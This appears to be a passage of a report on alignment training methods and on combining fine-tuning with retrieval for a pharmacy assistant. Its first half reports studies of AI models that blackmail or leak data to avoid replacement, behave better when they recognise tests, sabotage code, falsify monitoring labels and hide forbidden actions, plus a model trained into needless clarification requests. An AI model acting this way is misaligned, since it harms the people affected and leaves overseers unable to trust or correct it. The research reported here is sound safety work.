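The researchers also tried to teach Claude its constitution more directly, using synthetic document fine-tuning, the method Slocum and colleagues used to plant false facts. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other texts about the constitution. It started from about a hundred types of document, divided these into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several texts for each subtype. Some were critical of the constitution, because the researchers wanted the collection to resemble real writing. Claude then revised and scored the texts, and the researchers removed the weak ones.

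A second collection consisted of fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The researchers did not aim to cover blackmail or the other honeypots in any of the stories, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. Stories can describe a character's thoughts as well as actions, so the researchers used them to show an AI setting boundaries, coping with criticism of itself and staying calm. They are unsure whether this emphasis on psychological health was necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

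Training on a large collection of both kinds of text reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The starting figure is higher than the 22% above because it covers only the blackmail test and comes from a base model with a little ordinary chat training.) The rate kept falling as the collection grew, up to about 350 million tokens. That is over 100 times as much text as the advice data, so documents are an inefficient way to change this behaviour alone. Their advantage is that they cover the whole constitution.

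To compare training on documents with training on chats, the researchers turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with a lightly reworded version of the document. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, but they did only slightly better on open questions about values.

The proposed explanation is conjectural. A base model learns most of what it knows from documents, so it readily takes in new facts in that form. Chat training mainly teaches it how to use what it knows. If an assistant in the training data states facts about the constitution that are new to the model, the model may learn the facts, or it may learn that assistants invent things. Gekhman and colleagues raised the same worry in their work on unknown facts.

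A model could also learn to recite its constitution without following it. Models that recalled the constitution better did tend to do better on open questions and blackmail somewhat less. But the models also differed in how much text they had trained on, and more text could improve recall and conduct separately. A possible sign of recitation is that the models, even Opus 4.5, answered more in line with the constitution when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

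### Whether the gains survive reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning that usually follows SFT could undo these gains. To check, the researchers prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model. One received only ordinary SFT, and the other three were trained on constitution documents and then on different SFT data. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

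The versions that began better aligned stayed ahead throughout. However, this was a favourable test, because the rewards encouraged the same kind of conduct as the documents. It does not show what happens after long training that rewards only correct code or completed tasks. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which describes later experiments, acknowledges the same omission in its tests.

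Reinforcement learning also benefited from more varied data. Most of Anthropic's existing safety tasks were chats containing a harmful request, with little or no system prompt. The researchers kept the requests but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use. Performance on the honeypots improved somewhat faster. The model had still not practised acting as an agent, so even superficial variety seems to have made the model's good conduct less dependent on the plain chat format.

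### Model spec midtraining

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar combination on open models. The researchers first trained a base model on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, which is a document like Anthropic's constitution, and then fine-tuned it on example conversations. The first step is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training.

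In their simplest experiment, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After both stages, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

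The pharmacy's painkiller refusals are ambiguous in the same way. In the cheese experiment, the documents determined which rule the model learned from identical examples. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

Li and colleagues then used honeypots in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent it. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were single exchanges without tools. The table gives the average rate of misconduct.

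| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

When the examples contained no written reasoning, midtrained models also needed only about one fortieth to one sixtieth as many conversations to reach the same result. But the advantage shrank as the amount of data grew. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct with or without midtraining. Enough good demonstrations can therefore work on this test without midtraining, at least for one model. Since both approaches almost reached the best possible score, a harder test might still show a difference between them.

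The researchers also compared three specs that shared five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed sub-rules until it was as long as the second. Explanations and sub-rules both reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to prevent models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% with only the rules to 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. So explaining the reasons for rules has some value beyond adding detail.

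### A test on Gemini

Both studies come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried the same methods on Gemini 3 Flash, using a short list of desirable traits instead of a constitution. SFT on single-turn advice improved the model's behaviour on all four safety tests, by amounts ranging from mild to significant, and hardly changed its general abilities. The tests were quite unlike the training data. In one, the model played a therapist while another model played a client trying to get the therapist to confirm the client's delusions.

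Midtraining was much harder to get right. The team spent weeks without good results and often damaged the model's abilities. Its early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team got better results by starting from a base model and by using a fuller description of the traits, including when not to act on them. Most operators start from a model that already has chat training, so training on advice is much more practical for them than midtraining.

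The team also found a problem that could easily affect a pharmacy. To teach sensible caution, it wrote examples in which the model asks the user to clarify a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". Before training, the team now has a language model search each dataset for patterns that recur too often.

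### What this means for SFT

The advice data was SFT data, and training on the documents used the same next-token loss, so Anthropic's conclusion that demonstrations are often insufficient does not rule out SFT. Kutasov and colleagues say they mostly chose SFT because it is quick to experiment with, and that they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects. They give no figures for that comparison.

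The Gemini team compared the methods more directly by adding a worse answer to each example and training on the pairs. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers extremely improbable without making the good ones more likely. A modified version was sometimes slightly better than SFT but harder to keep stable, and the team decided it was not worth the trouble.

So the main problem is examples that show only what to do and cover only one kind of situation. Showing only what to do leaves out most of what the example's author knew. Reinforcement learning can also be too narrow, as the chat-based safety training of the Claude 4 models showed. The best SFT data also took a lot of judgement to produce. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, which meant comparing better and worse answers, and preference training uses the same kind of information.

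### What the honeypots leave untested

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small or medium-sized models, and they can't fully explain why the methods work. They caution that other developers may get different results with different base models and training systems. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from cheating on its tasks if reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

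Low scores on the honeypots may also be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, discusses evidence that this contributed to Sonnet 4.5's good results on Anthropic's alignment tests. The error may also run the other way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were still somewhat informative.

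More recent evidence is less encouraging than the perfect scores on blackmail. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published in July 2026, describes cases of leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

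Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because data that generalises much better than bare demonstrations can still fail to affect behaviour in many situations. But an operator should not assume that a model trained on well-reasoned answers will apply the reasoning everywhere.

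## Using the methods together: an agricultural adviser and the pharmacy assistant

The pharmacy needs replies in a fixed format, current facts and safe refusals, so it may well need more than one method. The usual pair is fine-tuning and retrieval. Their gains seemed to add up in a Microsoft study of farming advice from January 2024, but in a Hungarian comparison from that March, retrieval made fine-tuned models worse. The result depends heavily on the training examples, because a model trained without retrieved passages in its prompts can get worse at using them.

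### Microsoft's agricultural adviser

In *RAG vs Fine-Tuning*, Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could give farmers local advice. Asked when to plant trees, GPT-4 gave the same answer for Arkansas and Georgia, changing only the state's name. The researchers collected more than 23,000 PDF files covering 44 US states and ran their main experiments on 573 files about Washington State.

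1. Software extracted the text of each file along with its headings and tables, which simpler tools lose.
2. GPT-4 wrote questions from each section.
3. Llama 2 13B answered the questions with the help of retrieval.
4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B on the questions and answers.
5. GPT-4 graded each model's answers to 273 test questions, using a guideline for each question that listed what a good answer should contain.

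| GPT-4 | Accuracy against guidelines | Fully correct answers | Brevity (5 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 81% | 45% | 2.5 |
| With retrieval | 80% | 60% | 3.2 |
| Both | 86% | 61% | 2.5 |

On the first measure, fine-tuning gained 6 points, retrieval gained 5, and using both gained 11, exactly the sum of the two. On the stricter second measure, retrieval alone gained 24 points, and adding fine-tuning gained only one more, or about three questions. The stricter measure is closer to what a pharmacy needs, because an incomplete dosing instruction can be worse than no instruction. Fine-tuning also cancelled the gain in brevity.

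Llama 2 did less well. The fine-tuned version scored 68% alone and 77% with retrieval, while Meta's own chat version scored 76% alone and 75% with retrieval. One published answer from the fine-tuned Llama begins "Based on the information provided", although the model was working without retrieval and had been given no passages. It probably learned the phrase from training answers written by a model that had been given passages.

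Fine-tuning helped GPT-4 apply knowledge from one state to another. The researchers held back 1,000 questions that resembled questions from other states. GPT-4's answers closely matched the reference answers 47% of the time before fine-tuning, 72% after it, and 74% with retrieval added. This ability is useful when a pest has reached a county with no guidance of its own, but it would be alarming in a pharmacy, where a model might apply one medicine's dose to a similar medicine.

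### When retrieval made fine-tuned models worse

In *Investigating the performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and fine-tuning*, Lakatos, Pollner and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four models with 6 to 7 billion weights each. The test questions covered maize growing, urban monitoring and COVID-19, and answers were scored on how similar they were in meaning to reference texts. The average score was 0.34 without fine-tuning or retrieval, 0.36 with fine-tuning alone and 0.54 with retrieval alone. Using both together gave the lowest score, 0.31.

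The researchers also varied how closely a passage had to match the question before they added it to the prompt. Llama 2 without fine-tuning did best with a moderate threshold, while the fine-tuned version did best with one so strict that it rejected every passage.

These models are old and small, and the scores measure resemblance to a reference answer, so an answer with similar wording but the wrong dose would score well. Training also cut examples off at 256 tokens, while the retrieval prompts could run to 4,096, so the fine-tuned models were given prompts quite unlike their training data.

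There is a more general reason to expect the problem. If an SFT example contains a question and an answer but no passage, training on it can only teach the model to answer from its weights. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) makes this argument and proposes including the relevant text in the training examples. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that examples that depend on supplied text were rare in all three public training sets it examined.

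### Training with the passages in place

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) introduced retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, which trains a model on the kind of prompt it will get in use. A typical example contains a question, one passage that answers it and four distracting passages. The example answer quotes the useful sentence word for word, reasons from it and then gives the result. Training uses the ordinary SFT loss, which the model can lower by finding the right passage and copying from it, the skill the operator wants.

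The table gives scores for Llama 2 7B. The first two tests contain questions about medical research and Wikipedia articles, and the other three require a working command from a software library.

| Training and retrieval | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
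| Ordinary fine-tuning, then retrieval | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT, then retrieval | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

Adding retrieval to an ordinarily fine-tuned model lowered four of the five scores, which supports the Debrecen result with better tests. RAFT reversed these losses, but on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub it only matched fine-tuning without passages. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the very low scores in the first row mostly reflect answers in the wrong style, so comparing RAFT with them exaggerates how much it taught the model about reading. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 with retrieval and no extra training scored 41.5, higher than RAFT.

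One part of the recipe is wrong for a pharmacy. In some examples the researchers left out the useful passage but kept the correct answer, to make the model memorise it. This helped on some of their tests. But a pharmacy doesn't want its assistant to answer from memory, so in those examples the right reply would be that the leaflet doesn't cover the question and a pharmacist can help.

### Teaching a model to say the answer is missing

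Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, found that models trained in the RAFT style still answer when neither the passages nor their own knowledge contains the answer. Two of the three such models they tested never declined a question. Neither Llama 2 7B nor its search results had the answer to about a third of the questions in one of the three test collections, so this situation isn't rare.

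The researchers fixed much of this with 10,000 preference pairs and DPO. When the answer was missing from both places, the preferred reply was "I don't know", and they labelled even the correct answer as rejected because rewarding it would encourage guessing. They also added an SFT term to the loss because they noticed that DPO mostly made the rejected replies less likely. The resulting models answered correctly or rightly declined on 64% to 66% of questions, a higher share than the methods they were compared with.

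These pairs rewarded the model for answering when it knew an answer that the passages lacked. A pharmacy should reverse them, because every dose its assistant gives should come from a leaflet. Trust-Align is an existing method for this stricter training, and it uses preferences to teach models to answer only from retrieved documents. When *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested it, answer accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5% in a model with 7 billion weights. Some of this drop is intended, since the benchmark credits answers from a model's own knowledge, which Trust-Align discourages. But all three fine-tuned models that the paper tested, though more cautious, also attempted fewer of the questions they could have answered.

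### Results on newer models

Special training for retrieval may matter less than it used to. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) reports that the benefit of elaborate training methods shrinks substantially as models become more capable. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) found that training with distractors did not necessarily help on new subjects, and that a small Llama model handled a change in the retrieved text better before fine-tuning than after. A pharmacy chain that uses a strong current model should therefore test it without this special training first.

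The best recent case for combining the methods comes from nuclear engineering. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B fourteen past papers from an exam for US reactor operators, which has a pass mark of 80%. The original model averaged 52% and passed none. They then fine-tuned it on 3,577 official practice questions with worked explanations and added retrieval from government handbooks. With both changes, the model averaged just under 80% and passed eight.

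Most of the gain came from the explanations, and combining the two methods added much less than the sum of their separate gains. Most of the exam questions came straight from the practice bank. The researchers removed exact duplicates from the training data but not close variants, so the result is probably somewhat inflated.

Two details of this study matter more to the pharmacy than the pass rate. Before fine-tuning, the model did best when software split the handbooks along their own structure, but afterwards it did best with pieces of fixed length. An operator must therefore retune its search for each new version of the model. RAFT also did about 2 points worse than ordinary SFT, possibly because the explanations drew on different passages from those in the training prompts, so some explanations may have stated facts that were missing from the prompts. A pharmacist who writes example replies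 should have exactly the same passages on screen as the model will get.

Digital Green, which runs an advice service for small farmers, has tried another combination. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to list relevant facts, then had a second model turn the list into a friendly reply with safety precautions. The fine-tuned model gave 50% of the facts experts had listed, up from 26%, but the share of its facts that matched the experts' list fell from 64% to 53%. Singh and colleagues accept this trade-off because they consider a missing precaution worse than a slightly imprecise one.

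A pharmacy could not accept it for doses. Facts in the weights also go out of date, and *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) gives pesticide registrations as an example. The pharmacy could still divide the work the same way, using retrieval for the facts and a second step for the wording.

### What the combination costs

Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, compared the methods at BMW on questions about car manuals and internal records of faults. Retrieval was the most cost-effective. To include the cost of people's time, they calculated the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

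$$C = \frac{G + V + H(1-R)(1-S)}{1-R(1-S)}$$

$G$ is the cost of running the system once, $V$ is the cost of a person checking the answer, and $H$ is the cost of doing the task by hand. $S$ is the share of answers that are correct, and $R$ is the chance that the user tries again after a wrong one. The system costs more than manual work when $C > H$, which simplifies to

$$S < \frac{G+V}{H}$$

Sturm and colleagues assume that checking an answer costs 10 cents and doing the work manually costs a dollar, so a system that is right less than about 10% of the time wastes money. Their unadapted set-up fell below that threshold on the fault records, where each correct answer cost $1.43. The calculation holds only if the person checking notices every mistake. A customer asking about a dose usually can't spot an error, and the harm from an unnoticed one would far outweigh the other costs.

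The model itself is cheap by comparison. At the study's 2025 prices, a question to GPT-4o with ten retrieved passages cost about half a cent. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on nearly 14,000 short examples comes to about $13, but hosting the result cost $1.70 an hour, or about $41 a day. When the model also had retrieval, fine-tuning shortened the average answer about car manuals from 55 tokens to 21. The same reduction would save a pharmacy with 20,000 questions a day about $7.50 a day in output, much less than the hosting cost. The larger expense would be the pharmacists' time, since writing and checking 300 example replies at ten minutes each would take 50 hours.

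### Building the pharmacy assistant

The chain should write its tests first. It needs separate sets of questions for the four-part form, for facts in the leaflets and stock list, for requests to exceed a dose, and for ordinary questions about doses that the assistant should answer. It then writes a system prompt, sets a schema for the four parts and runs all the tests. It should rerun all four sets after each edit to the prompt because an instruction to be brief, for example, can easily shorten a warning.

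For retrieval, the pharmacy chain should put its leaflets in a document store. A direct database lookup is better for stock, which changes all day and where each question has one exact answer. The chain should first test the search by itself. In the Microsoft study, the top three results included the right passage for 81.5% of questions, and the top ten did for 93.6%. The top-three figure fell to 75% when the collection grew from 573 files to 3,888. The chain must then rerun the refusal tests with the leaflets in the prompt, because relevant documents can weaken refusals. When a leaflet changes, the chain only needs to repeat the test questions about that medicine and a sample of the rest.

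If the search keeps missing the right leaflet, the chain can train the embedding model without changing the answering model's refusals. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that training the two models separately worked about as well as training them together.

**Fine-tuning is needed only if the format still fails.** Once a schema is in place, the most likely remaining faults are in tone or in the content of each part. The training examples should look like real prompts, with the system prompt, the customer's question and the passages the live search returned, including wrong passages. Some examples should lack the right leaflet. Others should include the maximum dose and a customer who wants to exceed it, followed by a refusal that explains why.

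The chain could discourage memorising by replacing medicine names in the examples with random codes and varying the doses, so that the right dose appears only in the passage. Kaplan and colleagues found that training a model on facts about random codes did little damage to its other knowledge, although nobody seems to have tested this use.

Every test, including those of the search settings, must be rerun after fine-tuning. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) gives the same advice because fine-tuning can undo safety training. The results must also be kept separate, as these invented scores show.

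| Invented scores | Questions | Passed before fine-tuning | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-part form | 200 | 160 (80%) | 198 (99%) |
| Facts match the leaflet | 100 | 94 (94%) | 94 (94%) |
| Refuses to exceed a dose | 50 | 49 (98%) | 39 (78%) |
| Answers ordinary dose questions | 50 | 47 (94%) | 48 (96%) |
| All questions | 400 | 350 (88%) | 379 (95%) |

The new model approves a dangerous dose in 11 of 50 cases, up from 1 with the old model. Its total is still 7 points higher, so a manager who saw only the last row would release it. The chain should set a minimum for each row in advance and reject any version that falls below one of them.

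The chain should use preference training only if the assistant's judgement still fails. For example, the assistant might follow the form and quote correctly but hand over too few or too many worried customers. Training on comparisons between replies can improve this judgement if pharmacists agree about which reply is better. Digital Green's reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time about quantities such as dosages, and less often about advice that depends on local practice. The chain should have two pharmacists judge the same hundred pairs before it pays for thousands. If they often disagree, it needs a clearer policy first. After training, it should rerun all the tests and check a sample of ordinary answers for flattery and needless refusals that the scores may miss.

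The times in this table are rough estimates for a chain with a small technical team.

| Change | Who can make it | Time needed | Effect on each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and schema | Almost any operator | Hours | Slightly longer prompt |
| Retrieval | Almost any operator | Weeks to build, minutes to update | A search and a much longer prompt |
| Fine-tuning | Operators of open-weight models, or customers of a supplier that sells it | Weeks, mostly for writing and testing examples | Little change in speed, possible hosting fee |
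| Preference training | The same, but fewer suppliers offer it | Weeks to months | The same as for fine-tuning |
| Dose check | Any operator | Weeks, then upkeep with every leaflet | Almost no delay |

Many operators of closed models can't do preference training, because it needs either the weights or a supplier's service. OpenAI sold such a service and is closing it. A pharmacy chain without either option can have the model write several replies and a second model pick the one that best follows the pharmacists' policy, although every reply then costs more and takes longer. It could also move to an open-weight model, but would then have to redo all its tests. Some industries have little choice but to use open-weight models. Hwang and colleagues point out that nuclear operators are often not allowed to send plant data to an outside supplier, which rules out closed models however accurate they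 are.

### A dose limit outside the model

Even with all these steps, the model could still approve a dangerous dose. The chain should therefore enforce the limit with ordinary software that checks each reply before the customer sees it. This software should be in place before launch, whichever training the chain does.

A pharmacist keeps a table of the maximum single dose, the shortest interval and the daily maximum for each product and age group. The schema requires the model to put any dose it mentions into separate fields, along with the amount the customer has already taken. If the customer has taken $t$ tablets in the past 24 hours, the reply suggests $n$ more and the daily limit is $L$, the software releases the reply only if

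$$t + n \le L$$

It applies similar rules to the single dose and the interval. If the limit is six tablets and a customer has already taken six, it would block a reply saying that two more are fine, because the total would be eight. It would do so however persuasive the customer was and whatever the fine-tuning did to the model's refusals.

The arithmetic is trivial, but the numbers it needs may be missing or incomplete. A model might write "another couple won't hurt" in its reply and leave the dose field empty, so the software should send a conversation to a pharmacist whenever the customer asks about taking more and the fields are blank. The customer may not mention a cold remedy that contains the same painkiller, so the assistant has to ask about other medicines, and the table has to count by ingredient as well as by product. The check also can't catch bad advice that doesn't involve a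 dose.

The check doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it still works after a change of supplier. But it does depend on the table and the layout of the reply. Whenever either changes, or a manufacturer revises a leaflet, the chain should test the software on replies with deliberately wrong doses and confirm that it stops every one.
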